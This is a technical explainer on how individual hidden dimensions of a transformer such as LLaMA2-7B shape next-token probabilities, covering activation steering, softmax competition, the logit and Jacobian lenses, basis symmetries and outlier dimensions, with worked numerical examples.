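# Why different hidden dimensions of a language model control distinct output token distributions

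## Background: activations, blocks and next-token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To compute these probabilities, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activation vectors. Each position in a vector is called a dimension and holds one number for each token of the text. Anyone who can run the model can raise or lower one of these numbers, which changes the next-token probabilities. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that each dimension moves probability towards its own set of tokens. They say this explains why raising some dimensions within one component of a model helps with a task, while raising others hurts performance or has no effect.

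Feng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University and Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their argument draws on older work on interpreting a model's weights as lists of tokens, and depends on how transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, turn one vector into the next.

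### One token's path through the model

This section uses LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, as its example because Feng and colleagues ran their first experiments on the chat version. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024) found in *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* that open models since the first Llama have settled on much the same structure, so the steps below also apply to many other models, though their sizes differ.

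Suppose the text is "The capital of France is". The model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an embedding matrix with one row of 4,096 numbers for each of them. It starts by looking up the row for every token in the text, and the row for "is" becomes the starting vector at the last position. This vector then goes through 32 layers, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. (*Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the full list of the model's parts and their sizes.)

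The attention layer and the feed-forward network each compute a new vector of 4,096 numbers and add it to the old one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. Each attention layer of LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads that work in parallel. A head compares the query vector computed at "is" with the key vector at each position up to and including "is". These comparisons give each position a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. The head also computes a value vector of 128 numbers at each of these positions and outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. An output matrix then turns this average into a vector of 4,096 numbers,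 which is added to the residual stream.

In practice, the code joins the 32 results end to end and multiplies them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the 32 products, so one can study a head by itself. The joined vector has 32 × 128 = 4,096 entries, as many as the residual stream, but these are head dimensions until the output matrix mixes them into residual dimensions.

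The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Two matrices, G and U, each turn the 4,096 incoming numbers into 11,008. The network passes the first set through a nonlinear function, SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero. It multiplies the two sets entry by entry, and a third matrix, D, turns the 11,008 products back into 4,096 numbers:

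FFN(x) = D (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls this gated arrangement SwiGLU. Many textbook accounts, including *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), leave out the gate. Either way, the last step is multiplication by D.

Before each attention layer and each feed-forward network, the model also normalises a copy of the residual vector, leaving the residual stream itself unchanged. It divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies each by a learned factor. After the last layer, the model normalises the final residual vector in the same way and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This turns the 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, called logits, one for each token. The chat version's settings file, Hugging Face's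 *Llama-2-7b-chat-hf / config.json*, lists the embedding and unembedding as separate matrices, so a token's row in one can differ from its row in the other.

Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zₜ is the logit of token t, its probability is

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because every token shares the same denominator, tokens compete. In a vocabulary of three with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit rises to 2, the first token drops to 0.42 although its own logit has not moved. The program then picks a token, perhaps "Paris", adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again.

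### Three kinds of dimension

The path from "is" to "Paris" runs through three sorts of activation vector, and a single dimension has different connections in each.

| Dimension | Number in LLaMA2-7B | What it multiplies next |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head dimension | 128 in each head | A column of the head's output matrix, 4,096 entries long |
| Neuron | 11,008 in each feed-forward network | A column of the matrix D, 4,096 entries long |
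| Residual dimension | 4,096 | Columns of the input matrices of every later layer and, at the end, a column of the unembedding matrix, 32,000 entries long |

A neuron here is one of the 11,008 values inside a feed-forward network after its nonlinearity. Ferrando and colleagues also restrict the word to this meaning, but usage varies. *GAPS* (2026), a paper on steering, uses "neuron" for any component of a hidden state, including those the table lists as residual dimensions. Feng and colleagues note that the traditional "neuron" corresponds to a row of a weight matrix, whereas their own unit is a column. Two papers that describe changing a "single neuron" may therefore have changed different quantities.

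Neurons and output dimensions are easiest to confuse in the feed-forward network. In LLaMA2-7B, each feed-forward network has 11,008 neurons, but its output has 4,096 entries, and the model adds each entry to the residual dimension with the same index. Feng and colleagues count 4,096 dimensions when they steer one of these networks, so they are changing its output, and therefore residual dimensions, rather than its neurons. They count 128 dimensions in an attention head, so they intervene there before the output matrix.

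In this report, a block is the whole vector of activations from attention, a feed-forward network or the residual stream at one layer. The activations of a single attention head also count as a block.

Across their 32 layers, these blocks in LLaMA2-7B have 131,072 head dimensions and 352,256 neurons, each of which affects the rest of the model by adding to the same 4,096 residual dimensions. Only 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so the contributions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret for this reason.

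### A matrix product as a sum of columns

The link between one dimension and what it adds comes from elementary algebra. When a matrix W multiplies a vector x, the result is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, with the entries of x as the weights:

y = Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here Wᵢ stands for the i-th column of W. If W has the two columns (1, 0, 4) and (−1, 2, 0), and x is (2, 3), then the product Wx is twice the first column plus three times the second, or (−1, 6, 8). If x₂ goes from 3 to 4, the product becomes (−2, 8, 8). The difference is (−1, 2, 0), which is the second column. Changing xᵢ changes only how much of column i goes into the sum.

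The column Wᵢ is the output vector of dimension i. Feng and colleagues call it an atomic unit, or AU, and describe steering the number xᵢ as equivalent to steering the unit. For a neuron, the output vector is a column of D: the neuron's value varies with the text, but the vector it scales stays fixed once training ends. Ferrando and colleagues write the feed-forward network as the same kind of sum. (They treat activations as rows and not columns, so in their notation the output vectors are the rows of the matrix.)

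Multiplying an output vector of 4,096 numbers by the unembedding matrix gives 32,000 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. Sorting the tokens by these numbers shows which ones the vector promotes most. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to hidden states at every layer, treating each as though it were the output of the last layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that does the same for the columns of D and lets users search them by token. A residual dimension doesn't require the multiplication, because its column in the unembedding matrix already contains one number for each token.

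Such a list describes a dimension's direct effect, meaning its effect on the logits along the path that skips all later layers. How much of the total effect this captures is disputed. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", since layers communicate only by adding to it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes how much follows from that. A vector added at layer 10 is carried forward in the sum, but it also changes the input to layers 11 to 32, which respond nonlinearly, so doubling the vector may not double its effect. The logits follow from the residual vector by a simple rule only at the last layer, and even there the final normalisation intervenes. Before any experiment, the token list for a dimension in layer 31 is therefore more trustworthy than the list for a dimension in layer 3.

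### Steering, and how to compare two outputs

Steering means changing activations while the model runs in order to change its output. The weights stay as they are. In the most common form, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes as its basic setting, one replaces an activation vector h with

h + αv

where v is a fixed steering vector and α sets the strength. Researchers usually build v from contrasting examples. To make a model less toxic, for instance, they record its activations on toxic and on harmless text and take v from the difference. Steering is block-level when it changes the whole vector. Steering one dimension is the special case in which v is zero everywhere except at position i, and by the column formula it adds a multiple of one output vector to whatever comes next.

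Other methods multiply xᵢ, say by 1.5, instead of adding to it. Adding a positive amount always adds more of the output vector, but multiplying by 1.5 does so only if xᵢ is positive. If xᵢ is negative, multiplying subtracts more of the vector, which makes the tokens at the top of its list less likely. A claim that someone "strengthened" a dimension is therefore incomplete without the sign of xᵢ.

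To measure how far steering has moved a model's output, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence from P to Q is zero when P and Q agree on every token, and it grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. The order of P and Q matters. If P gives two tokens 0.5 each and Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 from P to Q and 0.37 from Q to P, using natural logarithms. Feng and colleagues use KL divergence to compare the next-token distributions that result from steering different dimensions at different strengths. A large value shows that two distributions differ, but not which tokens gained probability or whether those tokens have anything in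 common.

### The claim in two parts

In the first part of their proposal, Feng and colleagues argue that each dimension has its own output vector, which favours its own tokens, so steering a dimension should shift the model's output towards that dimension's token distribution. They also predict that stronger steering should bring the output closer to that distribution, whatever tokens the prompt had made likely.

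The second part uses the first to explain heterogeneity, the finding that steering different dimensions of one block has different and even opposite effects. On a yes-or-no question, steering a dimension should help if its output vector favours the correct answer, hurt if it favours the wrong answer, and at best do nothing if it favours unrelated words. Block-level steering adds all the output vectors in fixed proportions set by v, so it cannot raise the helpful ones without raising the rest. If this explanation is right, steering a few well-chosen dimensions could work better than steering the whole block, which is the paper's practical proposal.

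The two parts need separate evidence. The first is nearly guaranteed in a weak sense, since two different columns will almost always produce different logits. It becomes informative if the favoured tokens form a recognisable group, or if single dimensions differ from each other in a way that random directions through the same block do not. The second part could be false even if the first is true. For example, a dimension might favour "yes" along the direct path but change the model's accuracy mainly through its effect on later layers. Its token list would then be accurate but explain little about the steering.

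## How one dimension changes the probability of every token

A single dimension's effect is easiest to calculate in the final residual vector, where the arithmetic is short and nearly exact. In earlier layers, the same arithmetic gives only the dimension's direct effect.

### From one column to every probability

Let h be the final residual vector, which has n entries (4,096 in LLaMA2-7B), and let rms(h) be the root mean square of those entries. Let g be the list of learned factors, or gains, in the final normalisation, and U the unembedding matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. The logit of token t is

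zₜ = Σᵢ U[t,i] gᵢ hᵢ / rms(h)

so dimension i contributes U[t,i] gᵢ hᵢ / rms(h). Only U[t,i] differs from token to token. The other factors set how strongly the column counts for a particular text.

Now add d to hᵢ and treat rms(h) as fixed for the moment. Token t's logit changes by d aₜ, where aₜ is short for gᵢ U[t,i] / rms(h). Softmax turns this addition into a multiplication, and the new probability is

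p′ₜ = pₜ exp(d aₜ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(d aⱼ)

Steering the dimension therefore reweights the model's existing distribution. For a token with a starting probability of one in a million to become as likely as a near-certain token, its logit must rise by almost 14 more than the other token's.

The denominator contains every token's entry, so a positive entry doesn't guarantee a gain. For a small shift,

change in log pₜ ≈ d (aₜ − Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼ)

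The sum is the mean of the column, weighted by the current probabilities. If d and gᵢ are positive, token t becomes more likely only if its entry exceeds this mean. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the gradient of the logarithm of softmax's denominator is the probability-weighted mean of all the tokens' unembedding vectors. If the shift is large, exceeding the mean may not be enough, because d aₜ must exceed log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(d aⱼ), which is at least d times the mean.

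Raising the dimension makes tokens with entries above the mean more likely, and lowering it makes tokens with entries below the mean more likely. A negative gain swaps the two sets. A list of only the tokens at the top of the column therefore omits the set that becomes more likely when the dimension shifts the other way.

The dividing line between tokens that gain probability and tokens that lose it depends on the text, because the mean is weighted by the current probabilities. A token with a moderately positive entry can therefore gain after one prompt and lose after another. The logarithm of the ratio pₛ/pₜ, however, changes by exactly d(aₛ − aₜ), regardless of the other tokens' probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues describe a measure based on this difference that shows whether a component favours one token over another.

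Adding the same constant to every entry in a column has no effect, because it shifts all the logits equally and softmax cancels the shift. An entry of 0.3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other entries. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of how the language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, subtracts a mean logit, taken over either the whole vocabulary or the possible answers. The choice of mean matters because a component that promotes all the answer letters equally looks helpful when compared with the whole vocabulary, but doesn't affect which letter the model picks.

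Hidden dimensions can have distinct patterns of effects across the vocabulary, but they don't control separate groups of tokens. Each dimension's column in the unembedding matrix has an entry for every token, so two dimensions will usually promote many of the same tokens by different amounts. There are also too few dimensions to give each token its own. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports that vocabularies typically have 30,000 to 130,000 tokens, while residual vectors have 768 to 8,192 dimensions.

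### A four-token example

This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens, "yes", "no", "the" and "blue", and leaves out the normalisation. All four logits start at 0, so each token has a probability of 0.25. Dimension A has the column (2, −1, 0, 0) and dimension B has (0, 0, 2, −1).

| Change | yes | no | the | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| A raised by 1 | 0.757 | 0.038 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
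| A lowered by 1 | 0.028 | 0.560 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| B raised by 1 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.757 | 0.038 |
| A and B each raised by 0.707 | 0.446 | 0.054 | 0.446 | 0.054 |
| A and B each raised by 1 | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.476 | 0.024 |

Raising A increases the probability of "yes" to 0.757. The probabilities of "the" and "blue" each fall to 0.102, even though A doesn't change their logits, because their entries of 0 are below the column's mean of 0.25.

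Lowering A raises the probability of "no" throughout, but the probability of "the" rises to 0.257, when A is down by about 0.23, and then falls. The weight for "the" is below the mean at first, so the token gains. As probability moves to "no", the mean falls past 0, which leaves "the" above it, and the token starts to lose. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that most tokens rise and then fall in this way when one steers a simplified model in a fixed direction. Only the tokens with the most extreme scores along that direction keep rising or keep falling. They found the same pattern in eleven language models, where a few tokens dominate at high strength. In the limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt. So a small change in A may favour different tokens than a large one, even though the column is the same.

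The effect also depends on how undecided the model was. For small shifts, *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) approximates the KL divergence between the old and new distributions using the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction. For one dimension, this is half of d² times the probability-weighted variance of the column's scaled entries. A's column has a variance of 1.19 when all four tokens are equally likely, which predicts a divergence of 0.59 for a unit shift. The true value is 0.64. If "yes" instead starts with a logit of 4, giving it a probability of 0.948, the variance drops to 0.28, and the same shift raises that probability only to 0.994. Even a dimension with a striking token list will barely change the output at ordinary strengths if the tokens it separates are ones the model was very unlikely to produce.

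Suppose that "yes" is the right answer and that A and B belong to one block. Moving A by 1 brings the probability of "yes" to 0.757. Moving both A and B by 0.707 is a change of the same length, but it brings "yes" only to 0.446, where it ties with "the". This arithmetic underlies the argument by Feng and colleagues that steering a whole block dilutes the useful part. The main cause is that raising B makes "the" compete with "yes", rather than that the step along A is smaller. Even when A and B both rise by the full 1, "yes" reaches only 0.476.

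How much this matters depends on the scoring method. With both dimensions raised by 1, "yes" is still about 20 times as likely as "no", the same ratio as when only A is raised, so a test that compares only those two tokens would show no harm from B. Feng and colleagues score the model's response by exact match, so an unrelated token that becomes the most likely can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

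The dilution in this example arises because B favours an irrelevant word. If B had the same column as A, splitting the unit of length between them would raise the probability of "yes" to 0.883, higher than with A alone. Whether a whole block dilutes or reinforces the useful part depends on what its columns have in common, which algebra can't determine in advance.

Steering along a carefully chosen direction can still raise the probability of unwanted tokens. Park and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B after the words "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", trying to change the next verb from its base form to the third person. During the shift, adding their direction in the usual way also gave substantial probability to the unrelated word "to". A corrected method, which accounts for how softmax responds, moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains"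 and "operates" while giving much less to unrelated words. This correction can change many dimensions at once, so changing only a few is not the only way to limit unwanted tokens.

### What the final normalisation adds

So far rms(h) has stayed fixed, but it contains hᵢ and changes with it. Allowing for this gives the exact slope of a logit:

∂zₜ/∂hᵢ = gᵢ U[t,i] / rms(h) − zₜ hᵢ / (n rms(h)²)

The correction is proportional to each token's logit, so it shrinks or stretches all the logits by the same factor. This makes the model less or more confident without changing how the tokens rank.

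For an ordinary dimension, the correction is tiny. If hᵢ equals the root mean square, doubling it in a vector of 4,096 entries raises rms(h) by less than 0.04%. If hᵢ is 30 times the root mean square, doubling it raises rms(h) by 29%, and the contribution of every other dimension shrinks by 22%. Steering such a dimension adds its own column to the logits and also flattens the distribution that the other dimensions would produce.

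In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from holding the normalisation scale fixed in GPT-2 Small. They removed each attention head's output from the final residual vector, recomputed the normalisation and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the fixed-scale estimate. The estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without this normalisation.

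That figure is more a reason for caution about the method than an estimate of its error for single dimensions, because a head's whole output is usually a much larger change than a modest shift in one ordinary coordinate. The test also used raw logits, so part of the discrepancy may be a shift common to all tokens, which softmax would cancel.

A few neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalisation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons whose output vectors lie mostly in directions that the unembedding maps close to zero, so they directly promote or suppress almost no particular tokens. By lengthening the residual vector, they change how confident the model is while hardly affecting which token is most likely. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This made the model's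 predictions worse, but had no effect in a version without normalisation. The simple claim that each dimension controls its own token distribution is false for these neurons, because they change the spread of whatever distribution is already there.

### Dimensions in earlier layers

For a head dimension or a neuron, the output vector w takes the place of a column in U. Raising the activation by d adds d w to the residual stream, and along the direct path token t's logit changes by

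d Σⱼ U[t,j] gⱼ wⱼ / rms(h)

which is the earlier formula with a weighted sum over residual dimensions in place of one column entry. Everything said above about means, signs and competition applies again.

The gains are easy to forget, but leaving them out can change the ranking of tokens, whereas leaving out the scale doesn't. Suppose w is (2, 1), one token has the unembedding row (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Without gains, their scores are 2 and 1. With gains of 1 and 3, the scores are 2 and 3, and the order reverses. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the gain and holds the scale at the value from the actual run, so the contributions of all components add up to approximately the full logit. In *VASAE*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiply intermediate vectors by U directly.

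The direct path is only part of the effect. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the final vector after steering as

h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the residual vector at the steered layer, αv is the added vector, and R(α) is the later layers' contribution. A shift might add 2 to the logit of "yes" directly and also activate a later neuron that subtracts 3. The token list would show "yes" at the top even though steering made it less likely. Attention can also carry the change to later positions, where it affects tokens the model hasn't yet produced.

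For small shifts, the later layers can be summarised by a Jacobian, a matrix J that gives how much each entry of the final vector changes per unit change in each entry of the earlier vector. Adding a vector v to the earlier vector changes the final vector by roughly Jv. Because every layer adds its output to its input, J is the identity matrix, which copies v unchanged (the direct effect), plus terms for how the later layers' outputs change in response to v (the indirect effect). J differs from prompt to prompt, and the approximation becomes less accurate as the shift grows.

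Feng and colleagues leave out these complications in their theoretical argument. They multiply a hidden state by the unembedding matrix and infer that changing one activation changes the logits in proportion. From this they conclude that raising a dimension that is more active on correct answers tends to favour the correct answer. The proportionality holds for small changes, but it is not enough to support the conclusion, because the slope differs between tokens and can be positive or negative. A dimension may be more active on correct answers and still have a negative entry for the correct token.

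*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* compares direct and total effects for the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects, and finds that the total effect tracks the direct effect "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. For another component, nearly all of the effect on the answer ran through later attention heads. These components are whole heads and feed-forward networks, so the result doesn't transfer exactly to single dimensions, but the same later layers respond to both.

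Taimeskhanov and colleagues provide a second check. In their simplified model, which has no layers after the steered one, one can predict which tokens will dominate under strong steering by comparing how likely each token is after text about the target concept with how likely it is after other text. In real language models, this prediction held when they steered the final layer but did not generally hold at intermediate layers.

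### Reading intermediate vectors as tokens

The logit lens, in use since 2020, is a method of reading an intermediate vector as though it came from the last layer. Researchers can apply it to the whole residual vector at each depth to get a provisional prediction, or to one output vector to get the token list for one dimension.

The token list for an output vector accurately describes the vector's direct effect on the logits at any layer, apart from the approximation in the normalisation. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) confirms this for neurons in one of the last layers of GPT-2. The paper compared logit-lens readings with the change in the logits from altering only the neuron's direct path to the output, and the results differed only in magnitude. The list is less reliable as an account of what the dimension does in the model, because an early layer may write a vector for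 a later layer to use, in a form unrelated to the unembedding.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the logit lens unreliable and reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In an example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21. The paper attributes this to representational drift, meaning that the model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) similarly note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that only the last layers have to align with U. Earlier layers can still rotate, amplify and mix what they receive.

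More recent papers mostly accept these limits and work around them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers because readings from early layers can be badly calibrated. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats a clear reading as evidence that information is present, then changes the activations to test whether the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) describes two kinds of error: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model relies on may never appear near the top. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, classes the method as correlational, not causal.

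One remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer before applying U. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the correction as matching the intermediate vector's size and direction to those of the vectors the unembedding normally receives. But the correction is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it can learn to use whatever correlates with that prediction. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite evidence that, on problems with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and produce the final answer. It may therefore be unreliable for predicting the effect of changing one dimension.

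The Jacobian lens, from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the final layer over many texts, then applies this average before U. The logit lens is the special case in which the average Jacobian is the identity matrix, so it counts only the direct path. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the matrix is computed from the model's own response to small changes and isn't trained to produce readable answers. Multiplying a single dimension's output vector by this matrix and then by U gives a token list that includes the average indirect effect, which the logit lens omits.

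Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Qwen3.5-4B. They fine-tuned the model to show behaviours they had chosen, extracted the main directions of the weight change at each layer, and checked how highly each lens ranked a word naming the behaviour. The Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined the layers, because it ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers. A refined version, which averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the noisy groups, beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. Both versions of the Jacobian lens gave mixed results on directions taken from activations instead of weights.

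Such averages leave out how the later layers respond to a particular prompt, and they describe only small changes. Fitting them also takes a lot of compute, because the method needs one backward pass per residual dimension for each text, which would mean 4,096 passes in LLaMA2-7B. Changing the activation and running the model again is a simpler way to find the total effect of one dimension on one question.

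## When a single axis is more than an arbitrary choice

The previous section's formula for output vectors works for any vector added to the residual stream, so every direction has its own token list, not just single dimensions. Whether single dimensions are special depends on whether the model's axes could be rotated without changing its output. If so, the token list of dimension 1,000 depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, and an equivalent model with different axes would have a different list for that dimension.

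Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture or training makes its axes different from randomly chosen ones. Algebraically, whether a basis is privileged depends on whether its axes are head dimensions, residual dimensions or neurons.

### Attention-head dimensions

Let V be a head's value matrix, O its output matrix, x₁, x₂ and so on the incoming vectors, and a₁, a₂ and so on their attention weights. The head's output is

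O (a₁Vx₁ + a₂Vx₂ + …) = OV (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

Only the product OV affects the result. Now take any invertible matrix M with 128 rows and columns, and replace V with MV and O with OM⁻¹. The product stays the same, because

(OM⁻¹)(MV) = OV

The head gives exactly the same output for every text, but each of its 128 activations is now a mixture of the old ones, and its output vectors are the columns of OM⁻¹. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a head by its matrix products rather than its separate matrices.

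The four-token example from the previous section shows how rotating the axes changes token lists. Suppose A and B are the two dimensions of a small head, with the columns (2, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, −1) for "yes", "no", "the" and "blue". Rotating the head's axes by 45 degrees gives an equivalent head with the columns (1.41, −0.71, 1.41, −0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71, 1.41, −0.71). Neither new dimension favours only "yes", and changing either one is equivalent to changing both A and B. For example, raising the new first dimension by 1 gives "yes" and "the" a probability of 0.446 each, as raising both A and B by 0.707 does in the original head.

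M can also stretch an axis. If it makes an activation ten times as large, the output vector becomes ten times shorter, so adding 1 to that activation has a tenth of its former effect, but multiplying it by 1.5 has the same effect as before. Comparing dimensions by adding the same amount to each activation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying each activation by the same factor avoids this problem.

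Some models slightly restrict the choice of M. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one value matrix, and *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on storing models at low precision, notes that these heads must then share the same rotation. Queries and keys in LLaMA2-7B have much less freedom, because the model encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of their entries, and a change of axes has to be compatible with those rotations. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that a head with D dimensions is left with D free parameters instead of D², or 128 instead of 16,384. But the position encoding doesn't affect the value vectors, and the head dimensions that Feng and colleagues steer are averages of value vectors, so they keep the full freedom.

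### Residual dimensions

The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, but it can't be stretched arbitrarily. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for models that use the same normalisation as LLaMA2-7B. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths and is undone by its transpose Qᵀ. If we multiply everything that writes to the residual stream by Q (the embeddings, the output matrices of the attention layers and the matrices D of the feed-forward networks), the residual vector at every depth becomes Qh instead of h.

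Because Q preserves length, Qh has the same root mean square as h, and

Qh / rms(Qh) = Q (h / rms(h))

Rotating h by Q before normalisation gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, so replacing each matrix R that reads from the stream with RQᵀ undoes the rotation. A general invertible matrix would change the length of h by different amounts for different texts, so no fixed change to R could undo its effect.

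The gains differ between dimensions, which ties the normalisation to particular axes. But multiplying by the gains and then by R is the same as multiplying by a single matrix, R diag(g), where diag(g) has the gains on its diagonal. Once the gains are part of the next matrix, the remaining normalisation treats all axes alike. Models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by building the subtraction into the preceding matrices.

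The same steps turn the unembedding matrix into U diag(g) Qᵀ. Column i of this matrix is the token list of the new dimension i, and it is a weighted sum of all 4,096 old columns. The old directions still have the same effects on the logits, but they no longer line up with single dimensions.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the activations so that the first axes carried most of the variation, then deleted the last ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B, and the smaller model kept 99% of the original's performance on tasks it was given no examples of. For compression, the rotated axes were more useful than the ones training produced.

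Theus and colleagues found another sign that residual axes vary between models. They aligned the weights of separately trained GPT-2 models by rotating one model's residual stream and reordering its neurons and heads. They could then blend the two models' weights in any proportion with little or no loss of performance. With reordering alone, performance often dropped partway between the two models. Dimension 1,000 in one training run therefore has no natural counterpart at position 1,000 in another.

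### Neurons

To rotate the neurons of a simple feed-forward network D f(Gx), where f acts on each entry separately, one would replace G with QG and D with DQᵀ. The output would stay the same only if

f(Qz) = Q f(z)

for every z, and this fails for nonlinear functions such as SiLU. Take z = (2, −2) and let Q be the 45-degree rotation from the head example. Applying SiLU first gives (1.76, −0.24), which Q turns into (1.08, −1.41). Rotating first gives (0, −2.83), and SiLU then gives (0, −0.16). Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, extend the point to the gated networks in LLaMA2-7B, where the entry-by-entry product fails to commute with rotations too.

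One can still reorder the neurons by moving the corresponding rows of the input matrices and columns of D together. In a gated network, one can also multiply a neuron's row in the ungated input matrix by any nonzero number and divide its column in D by the same number. Using −1 flips the signs of the neuron's value and its output vector, which swaps the two ends of its token list. The choice of positive end is therefore a convention, although the line along which the neuron pushes the residual stream is fixed.

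*GaugeQuant* notes that one can rotate the neurons' values after the nonlinearity and have D undo the rotation. But no earlier matrix can absorb the rotation, so the program has to compute it every time the model runs. This extra step comes after the neurons and doesn't change them.

| Kind of dimension | Changes that leave the model's output the same | Freedom in LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head dimension | Any invertible mixing within a head | 16,384 free numbers per head |
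| Residual dimension | Any rotation or reflection, shared by all layers | 8,386,560 free angles for the whole model |
| Neuron | Reordering and rescaling | A choice of order and one scale per neuron |

Feng and colleagues steer head and residual dimensions but not neurons, so the architecture doesn't fix any of the axes they use. A rotated model would give identical answers, and its dimensions would also differ from one another in their output vectors, with some helping and others harming. Their finding of heterogeneity therefore doesn't depend on the axes being special, but which dimensions help, and which tokens they list, does depend on the choice of axes. If single dimensions in these blocks are better units than other directions, the reason must be how training sets the weights.

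### Outlier dimensions in trained models

In trained models, some residual axes behave differently from others. Tim Dettmers reported that, in large transformers, certain residual dimensions reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) then asked why these extremes line up with single dimensions in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If a model's axes were arbitrary, anything it represented should be spread over many dimensions, with roughly 1/√n of the total size in each, where n is the number of dimensions. Their model has 1,280 dimensions, so each should hold less than 3%.

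They trained a model with 200 million parameters and ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They counted any absolute value above 6 as an outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with outliers, and the outliers grew towards the later layers.

Because a threshold such as 6 is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. For the entries xᵢ of one activation vector with mean m, it is

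mean of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − m)²)²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each entry's deviation from the mean, so it is very sensitive to single outliers. If 1,279 entries follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis is about 74.

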